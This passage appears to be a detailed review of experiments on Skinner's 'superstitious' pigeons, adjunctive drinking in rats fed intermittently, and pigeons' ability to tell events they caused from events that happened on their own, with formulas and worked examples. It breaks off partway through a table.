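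The reply does not address the main disagreement. Staddon and Simmelhag disputed that chance pairings explain the rituals pigeons develop on free food, not that the rituals occur. Repeating the demonstration does not test that explanation. A ritual can also look unpredictable to an audience, especially with one bird on stage, even if most pigeons would end up behaving alike.

Still, both sides could have described their birds accurately if they watched different phases of learning. A lecture demonstration has to work quickly, and Skinner's daily sessions in 1948 were short. If they lasted five minutes, with food every 15 to 20 seconds, a bird would get 15 to 20 meals a day. It would then need between three weeks and a month to reach the 448 meals that Bird 49 had before it pecked the wall. If Skinner's birds had only one or two sessions, as Timberlake and Lucas guessed, they ate far fewer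 meals than that.

Staddon and Simmelhag's early data also fit this reading. In the first three sessions, three of their four birds had no single terminal behavior. Interim behavior was often more striking than terminal behavior at that stage. Birds jumped in the air, flapped vigorously, or moved their heads and limbs oddly. An observer who didn't note when in the interval these movements occurred could easily have taken them for rituals that food had reinforced.

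The interval between feedings also differed. Timberlake and Lucas cite later work in which pigeons almost never pecked the wall when the interval was longer than 12 seconds. Skinner mostly used 15 seconds, so his birds might not have pecked the wall however long he had watched. But when Timberlake and Lucas fed four untrained pigeons every 15 seconds for 50 sessions, two eventually pecked the wall in about a fifth of an observer's checks. One started around session 20 and the other around session 45.

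Neither difference fully rescues Skinner's interpretation. He watched his hopping bird for many hours, so it was not an early case. Its hopping continued until food came, which makes it terminal behavior by Staddon and Simmelhag's definition. That one bird shows that behavior other than pecking can persist in the last part of a one-minute interval, but not that chance selected the behavior. Timberlake and Lucas also found no strong evidence that an early period of varied behavior lasts long. In their first experiment, four pigeons were behaving much alike within two sessions, directing most of their movements at the hopper wall.

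## Experiments that test whether accidental pairing shapes the behavior

Even if pigeons behave alike, they could still be learning from chance pairings, because hungry pigeons may all tend to be doing much the same thing when food arrives. To test this, an experimenter has to change which movements food follows. If chance pairings shape the behavior, a bird that starts out turning in circles should keep turning, because free food will often arrive during a turn.

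Timberlake and Lucas ran several tests of this kind, most of them with four pigeons. They usually delivered food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days, in a chamber about 80 centimeters on a side. An observer recorded the bird's behavior every three seconds, and in later checks pairs of observers agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

With nothing else changed, the birds settled into a common pattern. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then returned and spent the rest of the interval at the hopper wall, bobbing their heads, swinging their necks like pendulums, stepping from side to side, bumping the wall with their breasts and scratching it with their feet. In the first experiment none of them pecked the wall, although pecking was the usual terminal behavior of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds.

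Most of Skinner's rituals appear somewhere in this pattern. Individual birds also differed recognizably, with some scratching more and others swinging their necks more. An observer who wrote down only each bird's most striking movement could have produced a list much like Skinner's.

### Changing what food follows

In their second experiment, Timberlake and Lucas trained two untrained birds to peck the wall for food and two others to turn in circles for it. The training took three days and ended with a session of 40 earned meals on a fixed-interval (FI) 15-second schedule. Food then came every 15 seconds regardless of what the birds did, and for 20 sessions their behavior was recorded by an observer who did not know which behavior each bird had learned.

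Pecking and turning both declined rapidly. In the small model of Skinner's loop, a movement that is already common should stay common because food keeps following it. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the usual wall pattern had replaced both movements.

Eldridge and colleagues interpret the results differently for the two birds that had learned to turn. They note that turning did not fall to zero and that activity at the wall did not increase. The disagreement may be partly about how to classify the birds' behavior. These two birds often stood nearly still beside the hopper, which Timberlake and Lucas describe as a form of wall-directed behavior but plot separately. On either interpretation, the training had a lasting effect, because the birds that had learned to turn also moved around the chamber in more varied ways than the birds that had learned to peck.

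The third experiment followed up Skinner's report that one bird switched from hopping to walking after he stopped the food and restarted it. Timberlake and Lucas took four pigeons that had settled into the wall pattern and withheld food for 12 sessions, by which time the birds stood still for almost the whole session. When free food resumed, they quickly went back to the wall. This is only weak evidence against Skinner, because Timberlake and Lucas interrupted the food once, and Skinner's bird resumed hopping after the first interruption and switched only after the second.

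In the next experiment, walking to the wall delayed food. Four experienced birds got food as soon as they had stayed close to the hopper for three seconds, so a bird that never left could eat much more often. Three of the four still walked away after each meal. The share of time they spent at the wall fell slightly, because the interval between meals was shorter and the walk took up more of it.

In a second version of this test, a bird could still bring its meal forward by staying at the hopper, but it got only one meal in each 18-second cycle. Time at the wall did not change consistently, but two birds returned to the wall slightly earlier when food depended on being there.

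A defender of Skinner could reply that most free meals had already arrived while these birds were at the wall, so the new rule added few pairings. The walking is harder to explain, because the birds kept doing it even though it lost them food.

In the fifth experiment, four untrained birds lost a meal if they went near the hopper during the interval, except in the first three seconds after eating. All four still began stepping, bumping and bobbing along the wall. One bird kept doing this despite the lost meals. Another soon began standing nearly still to one side, and the other two gradually shifted to circling and to bobbing toward the middle of the chamber.

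Consequences therefore seem to have mattered for three of the four birds. But the movements that replaced the wall pattern were not arbitrary, because other birds had already shown them when food came regardless of what they did. Timberlake and Lucas proposed that pigeons have a limited hierarchy of feeding-related patterns, and that when one pattern makes a bird lose food, another predictable one takes its place.

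### A feeder in the floor

Timberlake and Lucas explain these results as foraging behavior. In their account, pigeons already have patterns for finding food before the experiment begins, such as walking in search of it, scanning the ground, brushing aside loose cover and grasping things in the beak. Frequent meals make all of these patterns more likely. Which one appears depends on how soon the next meal is due and on the surroundings.

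On this account, the circling is the search pigeons normally make after eating at one spot, although it is useless in the cage because food comes only from the hopper. Animals usually find water in one place, however, and Timberlake and Lucas cite experiments in which pigeons stayed near the source after drinking instead of circling away.

To test the account, they moved the feeder from the wall to the center of the floor, where a pigeon would more naturally look for food. Four untrained birds got free food there every 15 seconds for 12 sessions. Two of them walked around the center with their heads toward the floor, much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. The third circled away after eating and then spent most of the interval stepping and bobbing at a side wall, and the fourth mixed circling with bobbing at the wall.

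The first two birds did what the foraging account predicts. But moving the feeder also changes which movements can come just before food, because a bird has to be near the center to eat promptly. So Skinner would also have expected some change in behavior, though he had no particular reason to expect it to look like foraging.

The other two birds are a problem for a simple version of the account, since no food ever came from the side wall. Timberlake and Lucas said they did not know what the wall pattern is for. They noted that young pigeons step, bump and bob their heads when begging a parent for food, and that females sometimes do similar things when soliciting food from a male. If begging counts as foraging, the account can explain many more behaviors, but it is harder to use it to predict what a pigeon will do in a new chamber.

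### A trained movement that came back

Eldridge and colleagues thought the training experiment lacked a baseline because nobody had watched those birds on free food before teaching them to turn or peck. So they gave three untrained pigeons free food, then trained a new movement, then made the food free again. Black shoe polish on each bird's head and neck helped two cameras locate its head 30 times a second.

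In the first 10 to 13 sessions, the three birds received free food every 15 seconds, a fixed-time (FT) 15-second schedule. All three moved back and forth near the feeder wall, much like Timberlake and Lucas's birds. They then learned to raise their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimeters across, near the back of the chamber. The experimenters chose this movement because none of the birds had made it before.

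When food became free again, the birds at first kept visiting the sphere. By the second or third session they had abruptly gone back to the feeder wall, and for a while each bird alternated between the two patterns. Eventually the patterns merged into a sequence in which each bird moved toward the sphere right after eating and returned to the feeder wall several seconds before the next meal.

Two birds still did this reliably at the end of the phase, after 20 and 33 sessions. The third bird had almost stopped going toward the sphere by session 18, but the behavior partly recovered over the next nine sessions.

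The trips came too early in the interval for food to follow them directly. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the birds had formed a behavior chain by accident. In an ordinary chain, only the last act produces food, and the earlier acts persist because they lead to it, as when a rat climbs a ramp to press a lever. Here food followed the whole sequence each time, so it could have maintained both the trip to the sphere and the return.

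They also point out that because the hopper stayed up for only five seconds, a bird standing at the feeder wall got to the food sooner and could eat more. Behavior at the end of the interval was therefore under a real contingency, but behavior at the beginning was not, so an old habit could survive there.

Two observations fit the chaining interpretation. Animals that learn the parts of a chain separately also tend to perform them out of order before the full sequence forms. And when Eldridge and colleagues stopped the food altogether, the sequence broke into its parts before both parts disappeared, as real chains can. Extinction took at most seven sessions. The trips had lasted for far more sessions on free food, so the free food was helping to maintain them.

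Accidental reinforcement may not explain the birds' trips toward the sphere. Even before the training, the birds sometimes made short trips away from the feeder after eating. Food may have prompted them to search in the direction where they had recently earned it. An experimenter could test this by withholding the next meal whenever a bird approached the sphere. If the trips continued, accidental reinforcement would not be maintaining them.

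### From earned food to free food

In many other experiments, researchers first train a response and then deliver food regardless of what the bird does. Accidental reinforcement is most likely under these conditions because the bird is already responding so often that food is bound to follow some of its responses closely.

Herrnstein reported in 1966 that pigeons kept pecking a key after a switch from earned to free food. But Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite several experiments, including one by Zeiler in 1968, in which response rates fell. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that Lachter and colleagues found declines at intervals from 5 to 240 seconds, even though the free food came at the same intervals as the earned food had. They conclude that closeness in time between pecks and food cannot maintain key pecking on its own.

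That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because making the food free also weakens the pairings. On an interval schedule, food always comes immediately after a peck. On a response-independent schedule, the delay depends on how often the bird pecks. If pecks occur at random at an average rate of $r$ per second, then:

$$\text{average time from last peck to free food} = \frac{1}{r}$$

The average delay between a bird's last peck and the food is one second if the bird pecks once a second, and ten seconds if it pecks once every ten seconds. Slowing down a little therefore lengthens the delay, which should slow the bird down further. Pecking could collapse this way even if reinforcement depended only on how soon food followed a peck.

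According to Gomes-Ng and colleagues, Catania and Keller (1981) made earned food resemble free food, for example by inserting a delay between the response and the food. Animals still responded at higher rates than they did with free food. The delay therefore does not fully explain the difference in response rates, and the animals were at least somewhat sensitive to whether food depended on what they did.

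Observer's *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to a psychology magazine, cites another argument against closeness in time, based on Hammond's 1980 work. Suppose an animal earns some reinforcers by responding, and the experimenter adds free ones when it has not responded, until a reinforcer is equally likely either way. The earned pairings all remain, but ΔP is now zero, and the animal stops responding reliably.

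*Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements* (Neuringer, 1970) provides the best evidence that accidental pairing does shape behavior. Untrained pigeons got food for each of their first three pecks at a key. Food then came at varying intervals whether or not the birds pecked, and they kept pecking. Three rewarded pecks are very little training, so this persistence is hard to attribute to a deeply ingrained habit.

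Each peck in that experiment also produced a flash of light, which might itself have become rewarding. A 1989 replication left out the flash, and free food still maintained the pecking. The replication also measured the time between the bird's last peck and each free meal. Food rarely, if ever, arrived at the moment of a peck. If accidental reinforcement kept these birds pecking, it worked across delays, and anyone who explains the pecking by closeness in time has to specify how long the delay can be.

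Neuringer's result contrasts with Timberlake and Lucas's second experiment, in which birds with much more training stopped pecking the wall. The experiments differed in several ways, but Timberlake and Lucas thought the lit key was important. In their view, a pigeon that learns to peck a lit key is directing a natural feeding movement at a conspicuous target, and from then on frequent food and the sight of the target can elicit the pecking. They also suspected that the birds in the older experiments directed plenty of behavior at the wall between the recorded pecks.

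### Why a lit key is a problem

Pigeons can come to peck a lit key through autoshaping, without reinforcement of pecking. In the experiment in which Brown and Jenkins discovered this effect, described in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once in 160 trials, and most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Birds in control groups, for which food never followed the light, did not reliably peck.

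Several early experiments on free food used colored keys or flashing lights, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that these may have elicited the pecking. The objection is strongest when a light is correlated with food, for instance because food is more frequent when the key is red than when it is green.

*Maintenance Of Key Pecking By Stimulus-Contingent And Response-Independent Food Presentation* (1973) tested whether accidental pairing with food explains key pecking in three untrained pigeons. The birds received food regardless of what they did, in two alternating conditions with different signals. When the food schedules differed between the conditions, the pigeons pecked at high rates. When the schedules were the same, so that the signals carried no information about food, pecking dropped substantially, even in cases where the birds got more food overall. Accidental reinforcement would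 predict more pecking in those cases, because more food creates more opportunities for chance pairings.

Epstein and Skinner (1980) reported a similar result in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*. They showed hungry pigeons a moving dot before each delivery of food, and the birds pecked rapidly at the dot. When the dot no longer predicted food, pecking fell almost to zero, although food kept coming. The pigeons had been pecking fast enough for food to follow many of their pecks by chance, but these accidental pairings did not keep them pecking.

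Then Epstein and Skinner stopped the food, and each bird began pecking again at nearly 200 pecks a minute. Reinforcement of these pecks cannot have caused the burst, because no food was delivered. An old response can therefore return just because food has stopped, which can mislead researchers who interrupt free food in an experiment.

This objection is weaker against Neuringer's result than against most others. A key that stays lit whether or not food is near gives a pigeon little information about when to expect food, and removing the flash in the replication did not change the outcome. Still, the key was an obvious thing to peck, and pigeons eat by pecking, so the same three earned meals might have had much less effect on a movement such as preening.

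### Doves and chickens

If accidental pairing determines which ritual an animal develops, rituals should differ among animals of the same species, with no particular reason to differ between species. Fernandez and Timberlake (2020), in *Superstition revisited*, fed several kinds of bird on fixed-time schedules and found nearly the opposite. Ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much as pigeons do. Bantam chickens spent almost all their time scratching and pecking at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when looking for food. Birds of the same species did not develop the individual rituals that Skinner described.

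The Brelands' chicken also scratched, but it had to work for its food. The bantams scratched even though they were fed without having to do anything, so scratching does not seem to depend on any particular training. Fernandez and Timberlake also compared male and female pigeons and found support for the differences between earlier studies. This may be relevant to the dispute over pecking, because Timberlake and Lucas used only females.

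Accidental pairing could still affect the details of a species-typical behavior. It might determine which foot a chicken scratches with, or where in the cage it scratches. Categories as broad as "scratching" would miss these effects. But Skinner thought accidents also explained larger differences, such as why one bird turned and another tossed its head.

Not every later experiment has contradicted Skinner. Gomes-Ng and colleagues list a 1990 pigeon study by Justice and Looney alongside his among reports that animals behave as if a contingency existed when there is none. Ingvarsson and Fernandez are more skeptical of studies that, like this one, set out to measure individual rituals. They object that some did not define the responses clearly, and that some took the presence or absence of a single response as proof for or against accidental reinforcement.

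### Keeping up a behavior that something else started

Timberlake and Lucas considered a compromise in which food first elicits a common pattern and chance pairings then maintain it. If so, they argued, birds should start out alike and become less alike over time, because each experiences different chance pairings. They had no precise measurements, but they had the impression that behavior instead varied more at first and then settled into the common pattern.

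Their argument assumes that accidental reinforcement would make the birds behave differently from one another. If food almost always arrives while a pigeon is at the hopper wall, it will reinforce being there in every bird, and the birds will stay alike. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the compromise, and the fifth experiment gives the compromise some support. The wall pattern appeared in all four birds even though it reduced the food they received, so reinforcement was not needed to start it. The pattern then declined in three of them, which suggests that food arriving at the wall normally helps maintain it.

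Accidental pairing plausibly had a similar effect on Neuringer's pigeons, which had already earned food by pecking, and on Eldridge's, which had learned to visit the sphere. It may sustain such behavior for weeks or change when the behavior occurs within the interval. There is much less evidence that it can turn an arbitrary movement into a new ritual, and that evidence still comes largely from Skinner's birds.

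## Excessive drinking and other behavior induced by intermittent food

In 1961, the psychologist John Falk reported that hungry rats drank enormous amounts of water when their food came in small, spaced pellets, even though they were not thirsty. *Making Animals Alcoholic* (Ramsden, 2015) recounts how he found this by accident. Falk planned to damage part of the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control eating, and see whether rats would then press a lever more for food. The rats earned 45-milligram pellets on a variable-interval (VI) 1-minute schedule, with a water bottle in the cage. Before operating on any of them, Falk noticed that they drank after every pellet and consumed half their body weight in water in three hours, so much that he was sure the spout was leaking.

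Falk (1977) reports in *The origin and functions of adjunctive behavior* that rats fed intermittently drink about ten times as much as rats that get the same food in a single portion and stay in the cage just as long. In a three-hour session, they drink roughly 100 milliliters instead of 10.

Falk called the drinking absurd because hungry rats normally drink less than usual. These rats were also short of energy, yet they heated a large volume of water to body temperature and then excreted it. They came close to poisoning themselves by diluting the salt in their blood.

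The drinking also develops when food arrives regardless of what the rat does. A rat on a fixed-time (FT) schedule with a water bottle is in much the same situation as Skinner's pigeons, but the experimenter can count every lick. Researchers have therefore tested explanations of this drinking far more thoroughly than explanations of turning or head tossing.

### Interval, hunger and other induced acts

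The amount a rat drinks depends on the time between pellets. Falk tried fixed intervals from two seconds to five minutes. Drinking increased with the interval up to two or three minutes and was low again at five. Researchers later found the same rise and fall in the drinking of rhesus monkeys and in pigeons' attacks on other birds.

López-Tolsa and Pellón report more licks per minute when pellets are 30 or 60 seconds apart than when they are 120 seconds apart. This seems to put the peak at a much shorter interval, but a rat can drink more after each pellet and still lick less per minute if the pellets are farther apart.

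Hunger matters too. The further experimenters reduced the animals' body weight, the more the animals drank, attacked, or licked at a stream of air.

Other activities that increase under intermittent food include wheel running, eating non-food items, and biting, which researchers observed in squirrel monkeys. Pigeons attack another pigeon, or a model or photograph of one. Wheel running is disputed because some researchers think the food schedule affects the timing of rats' running but does not increase the amount.

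Intermittent rewards other than food can also induce such behavior. Rats developed it when they got water or access to a wheel at intervals, and people did when they received money, played games or solved problems. Children drank more, and adults paced or smoked. *Whatever Happened to Adjunctive Behavior?* (Kupfer and Allen, 2023) suggests that several human problem behaviors may have a similar origin. But people pace and smoke for many reasons while they wait, so a convincing human experiment would need a comparison like Falk's, in which the same rewards come all at once.

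### Dry mouths and chance pairings

Dryness from eating pellets does not seem to explain the excessive drinking, though it could explain a sip after each pellet, and therefore many sips when food comes in many small portions. A pellet is just as dry when the next one is five minutes away, yet rats drink little at that interval. Rats fed intermittently will also lick a stream of air, which does not wet the mouth. And hungry rats do not become heavy drinkers if they get their pellets freshly ground into powder every 60 seconds. The deciding factor in that case seems to be how much the rat uses its mouth just after food arrives.

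Heavy drinking takes time to develop, whereas a dry mouth should make a rat drink from the first pellet on. In *The development of adjunctive drinking by rats*, Keehn and Stoyanov (1986) gave eight rats food on a fixed-interval (FI) 60-second schedule for 20 sessions. Over that time, the rats drank increasingly often and sooner after eating, but they licked no faster and the average drink lasted no longer.

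Several behaviorists proposed Skinner's explanation, that food had happened to arrive while the rats were drinking and had reinforced the drinking. Falk rejected this because the rats drank just after a pellet, when the next one was usually a long time away.

A defender of accidental reinforcement could answer that the drinking was at first closer to the next food delivery and moved later. A little evidence on this comes from one rat that got free food every 50 seconds in *Licking Response Distributions Associated with the Acquisition of Schedule-Induced Polydipsia* (1973). At first the rat drank about equally at all points in the interval, so some licks must have come shortly before food. But it began to drink more only after most of its drinking had moved to the period just after a pellet, which happened within the first session.

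### Displacement and arousal

Falk compared the rats' drinking to what the ethologist Niko Tinbergen called displacement activities, which have no obvious use at the moment they occur. Birds, for example, sometimes break off a fight and preen. Falk thought that a hungry rat that gets one small pellet at a time is in a similar conflict between staying, because food keeps coming, and leaving, because there is so little of it. Drinking, he suggested, gives the rat something else to do and so keeps it at a feeding place that may still be worth the wait.

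The conflict is probably real, since animals will work to switch off an intermittent food schedule temporarily. Falk's account of the drinking's function is more speculative. He based it on an analogy with ecosystems, in which a greater variety of species is supposed to make each population more stable, but he admitted that the ecological evidence for this was not fully persuasive.

A related view is that waiting for food is stressful and drinking relieves the stress. Alcohol researchers took up Falk's method in the 1960s because it got rats to drink enough alcohol to become drunk, which almost no other method had done. One of them, David Lester, suggested that the unpredictable timing of the food made the rats anxious. But rats also drink heavily when food comes exactly once a minute, so unpredictability can't be essential. When the rats went back to their home cages, the excessive drinking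 soon stopped.

Some brain researchers still describe the drinking as a way of coping. *The development of compulsive coping behaviour is associated with a downregulation* calls it "anxiolytic" (anxiety-reducing). The experimenters took away the water bottle from half of 48 trained rats for one session, supposing that this would make those rats more stressed and frustrated. In *The development of compulsive coping behavior depends on dorsolateral striatum dopamine-dependent mechanisms*, the 60 rats differed widely. Some drank compulsively, and others never took up this kind of drinking. If the schedule distresses every hungry rat and drinking is how rats cope, it is unclear how the rats in the second group coped.

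Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation of interim behavior, that other motives take over when food is improbable, has a similar problem. In *A Theory of Behavioral Contrast*, Killeen (2014) discusses an experiment by Williams in which pigeons alternated between two food schedules. On one schedule, Williams added a signal that food was available, which left the birds plenty of free time for interim activities. If those activities satisfied a motive that builds up, the birds should have needed them less on the other schedule, and their pecking there should have changed, but it did not.

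### Food as a trigger

Another account, which psychologists call induction, is that food itself makes a set of activities more likely, and the animal performs whichever of them its surroundings allow. This would explain why the drinking follows a pellet, without requiring the drinking to be paired with the next pellet.

The kind of reward seems to matter. Rats will work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, but Behaviorist Book Club's *Spaced food but not electrical brain stimulation induces polydipsia and air licking* describes an experiment by Ramer and colleagues (1977) in which only food induced excessive drinking and air licking. If a chance pairing with any reinforcer were enough to produce these behaviors, brain stimulation should have produced them too.

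López-Tolsa and Pellón give more direct evidence. Their rats pressed a lever for food on an FI 15-second schedule and drank early in each interval. The experimenters then mixed in some 45-second trials without food. On these trials, lever pressing peaked at about 15 seconds and then fell by half. This left the rats time to drink, but they drank only in occasional, irregular bursts. They also drank much less at the start of a trial if the previous one had ended without food, so a pellet seemed necessary to start the drinking.

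This result counts against the idea that rats drink because food is improbable. In the last 30 seconds of a long trial no food was coming, and the rats mostly went on pressing the lever. (Staddon and Simmelhag's Bird 47 did go back to turning when food became improbable, so the two experiments point in different directions.)

Induction alone does not easily explain how much rats drink. Hungrier rats drink more, which suggests that food has a stronger effect when the animal wants it more. Yet rats that got their least preferred flavor of pellet drank more than rats that got their favorite. López-Tolsa and Pellón attribute this to competition between behaviors. Rats waiting for a favorite pellet put their heads into the food magazine more often and had less time to drink. This explanation can be added to an induction account, but then the amount of drinking no longer measures how strongly food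 induces it.

### Reinforcement across a delay

Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón argued in *Adjunctive behaviors are operants* (2013) that food strengthens the drinking that comes before it, even if many seconds separate the two. This is still accidental reinforcement, since the food does not depend on the drinking. Unlike the explanation that Falk rejected, theirs does not require the drink to come right before the pellet.

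Their case rests partly on similarities between drinking and ordinary operant behavior. Rats learn to drink at about the same rate as they learn to press a lever for delayed food, and both activities come in bursts separated by pauses. Drinking is also sensitive to its consequences, since rats drink less if each lick delays the next pellet. Williams and Williams's pigeons, in contrast, kept pecking a lit key when a peck cancelled the food. By this kind of test, drinking looks more like an operant than that pecking did.

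The argument depends on how quickly the effect of food fades for responses made further and further before it. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, a study of two strains of rat, describes the decline with this formula:

$$\text{influence} = c\,e^{-\lambda t} + b$$

Here $t$ is the time from a response to the next reinforcer, and "influence" is the probability that the rat will repeat the response in the next interval. The constant $b$ is the probability that remains after a very long delay, $c$ is how much food adds to it when there is no delay, and $\lambda$ is how fast that addition fades as the delay grows.

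Killeen proposes that the curves for drinking and lever pressing have different shapes. For drinking, the effect of food starts lower but fades more slowly. Leaving out $b$, and writing $d$ for drinking and $p$ for pressing, the two curves cross at:

$$t^{*} = \frac{\ln(c_p/c_d)}{\lambda_p - \lambda_d}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $c_p = 1$ and $\lambda_p = 0.2$ per second for pressing, and $c_d = 0.4$ and $\lambda_d = 0.05$ per second for drinking. The curves then cross about six seconds before food. The curve for pressing is higher two seconds before food (0.67 to 0.36), while the curve for drinking is higher twenty seconds before food (0.15 to 0.02). The rat should therefore drink early in the interval and press late, although the same pellet reinforces both.

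With these numbers, drinking at long intervals is hard to explain. A drink that ends 110 seconds before the next pellet gains less than 0.002, yet Falk's rats drank heavily with two or three minutes between pellets. Either the curve for drinking is much flatter, or something else maintains the drinking. The curves also have to come from separate experiments that vary the delay, because inferring them from when rats drink and then using them to explain when rats drink would be circular.

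López-Tolsa and Pellón suggest that rats first learn to drink close to the next pellet, and that activities such as pressing a lever or checking the magazine later shift the drinking earlier, toward the previous pellet. The drinking might then persist as the first link in a chain of behavior, like the trips to the sphere in the experiment by Eldridge and colleagues. In support, they cite a test in which rats had learned to drink and then press a lever. When the experimenters removed the lever and delivered the food without requiring a response, the rats had more time to drink, but at first they drank less. The effect was small and disappeared within about eight intervals.

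### Three experiments on licking

López-Tolsa and Pellón describe three experiments directly relevant to whether induction or delayed reinforcement explains excessive drinking. In the first, which Álvarez and colleagues published in 2011, rats got a free pellet every 120 seconds, 30 times a session. One group had water only in the first 30 seconds of each interval, and the other only in the last 30. Both groups came to drink more than they needed. When the experimenters switched the times, each group shifted its drinking to the new period.

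Rats therefore do not drink only right after eating. Those in the second group could not drink until 90 seconds after a pellet, when the next one was close, so neither a dry mouth nor a low chance of food explains their drinking well. Delayed reinforcement explains it better, because food soon followed the drinking. But if closeness to the next pellet were the main influence, the second group should have drunk more than the first, and it drank less. López-Tolsa and Pellón attribute this to competition from visits to the food magazine. The title of Álvarez and colleagues' paper stresses that food makes rats take up drinking faster after eating than in anticipation of the next pellet.

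In the second experiment, a rat had to lick 20 times to get a food pellet, which came 30 seconds after the twentieth lick. Each of these rats was paired with a yoked control, which got food at the same moments whatever it did. After 15 sessions, the rats that had to lick for food licked about 40 times a minute and the controls about 10. The difference was also fourfold in an earlier experiment, in which licking shortened the wait for food from 90 seconds to as little as 30.

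Both groups received the same food at the same times, so induction by food cannot explain the difference. A pellet that arrives half a minute after licking can evidently control it. The result shows much less about ordinary schedule-induced drinking, in which food does not depend on licking. The controls provide better evidence about that, and they hardly developed the habit.

López-Tolsa and Pellón attribute the controls' low rate of licking to the scarcity of food. Pellets came about every 200 seconds at the start of training and about every 100 seconds at the end. But most of this range is close to the interval at which Falk's rats drank the most. The controls had closeness in time between licking and food but no contingency, and they licked a quarter as much as rats that had both. This makes it harder to accept a claim that López-Tolsa and Pellón share with Skinner, that closeness in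 time is enough for reinforcement without contingency.

The third experiment varied the number of feedings in a day. Ten rats got free food every 30 seconds, five of them 60 times a session and five 30 times, until each had received 1,200 pellets. López-Tolsa and Pellón expected longer sessions to work better because they would give each rat more chances to drink shortly before food. Four of the five rats in the 60-feeding group became regular drinkers, compared with two of the five in the 30-feeding group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and by the end they licked at similar average rates.

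Early in training, the rats first licked 22 seconds after food in one group and 16 seconds after it in the other. Later they first licked at about 10 seconds. This change fits the claim that drinking began near the next pellet and moved backward through the interval, but it also fits rats that seldom drank early in training. If eating takes up the first 10 seconds, a rat that takes one drink at a random moment in the remaining 20 will start, on average, 20 seconds after food.

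The second experiment is the strongest of the three. It establishes that delayed food can reinforce licking, but not that delayed food creates the habit when licking has no effect. An activity that food induces can also be sensitive to its consequences, just as people can learn to suppress a cough. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2024), in *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name!*, favor reinforcement over induction but describe the question as still open. The two may well work together, with food inducing the drinking and later food affecting how much of it persists.

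### Rituals early in the interval

Staddon and Simmelhag had Falk's rats in mind when they repeated Skinner's experiment. The rats had shown that a feeding schedule can produce a conspicuous, persistent activity that food rarely follows closely, and Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were similar. A pigeon without a water bottle cannot drink after eating, but it can turn in circles or flap its wings. This explanation does not fit the bird that hopped until each meal. Nobody can say how many of Skinner's rituals it does explain, because there is no record of when most of them occurred.

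If Killeen and Pellón are right, accidental reinforcement could still produce a ritual that occurs early in the interval between feedings. When food comes every 15 seconds, a turn made five seconds after one feeding comes only ten seconds before the next, and rats learned to lick for food that came 30 seconds later. The delay between the ritual and the food would then be poor evidence against Skinner, but his account would still need to explain why pigeons of the same kind tend to make the same few movements.

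Another experiment by López-Tolsa and Pellón suggests a smaller role for chance. Ten rats got a pellet every 60 seconds if they had licked at least 10 times since the last one. They could lick at any time in the interval, and they settled into different habits. Three drank just after the pellet, three in the middle of the interval and four just before the next pellet. López-Tolsa and Pellón think these differences probably began in the first sessions. If so, accidents early in training can determine when an animal does something, even when the food schedule and the animal's nature determine what it does.

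## Direct tests of which action gets credit for a reward

An animal that repeats a useless movement after getting free food may be unable to tell events it caused from events that happened on their own. Peter Killeen tested this in 1978 by having pigeons report whether they had caused an event. According to Gomes-Ng and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, a pigeon pecked a lit key in the center of a panel. On some trials a peck turned the key off, and on others it went off by itself. Two side keys then lit up. The pigeon earned food only if it chose the right-hand key when its peck had turned the center key off, or the left-hand key when the center key had gone off by itself.

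The birds answered correctly on 80 to 90 percent of trials. They were more likely to choose "I did it" if the light had gone off soon after a peck, and also if that answer earned more food. Killeen argued that Skinner's explanation implies a "gross breakdown in an organism's ability to detect causality", which his birds did not show, and he concluded that superstition comes from bias.

### Sensitivity and bias

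Sensitivity is how well a subject's answers separate the events it caused from the events it didn't. Bias is a preference for one answer, whichever is correct. Suppose a pigeon causes the light to go off 100 times, and the light goes off by itself another 100 times. All the bird has to go on is a rough impression of how closely the event followed its last peck. With invented numbers:

| Bird's impression | Bird caused it | Bird did not cause it |
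|---|---|---|
| Right after a peck | 70 | 10 |
| Hard to say | 20 | 20 |
| Well after a peck | 10 | 70 |

If a correct "I did it" earns four seconds of food and a correct "I didn't" earns one, the bird gets more food by answering "I did it" when in doubt. It is then right 160 times out of 200 and gets 430 seconds of food, compared with 370 if it answers "I didn't" when in doubt. If the food times are swapped, it should answer "I didn't" when in doubt, and it is again right 160 times. Its sensitivity is the same before and after the swap, but it wrongly answers "I did it" 30 times before and 10 times after.

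In general, if $q$ is the probability that the bird caused the event, given its impression, and $R$ is the amount of food for each correct answer, "I did it" is the better answer when:

$$q > \frac{R_{\text{didn't}}}{R_{\text{did}} + R_{\text{didn't}}}$$

If a pigeon gets four seconds of food for correctly indicating that it caused an event, and one second for correctly indicating that it didn't, it gets the most food by indicating that it caused the event whenever the chance that it did is above 20 percent.

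Gomes-Ng and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias separately:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{\text{correct claims}}{\text{missed claims}} \times \frac{\text{correct denials}}{\text{false claims}}\right)$$

$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{\text{correct claims}}{\text{missed claims}} \times \frac{\text{false claims}}{\text{correct denials}}\right)$$

In base-10 logarithms, the example bird's sensitivity is 0.66 under both sets of payoffs, while its bias changes from +0.29 to −0.29.

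A pigeon that keeps pecking when food comes regardless may therefore be able to tell that its pecks do nothing. Useless pecks take little effort, and a bird that wrongly stopped pecking could miss meals (later models calculate when it is worth risking useless responses). But Killeen's birds earned food for noticing what they had caused, and they had many trials in which to learn. Skinner's birds had no such training, and they may not have used this ability without being rewarded for it.

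### Why food is harder to judge than a light

Killeen's pigeons judged a light, whereas Skinner's received food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues compared light, food and a three-second blackout in six pigeons. A peck produced the event half the time, and otherwise the event came regardless of pecking. Three birds used the left key to answer "I did it", and the other three used the right. The table pools the birds' answers from the last ten sessions with each event.

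| Event | "I did it" when the bird had | "I did it" when it had not | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
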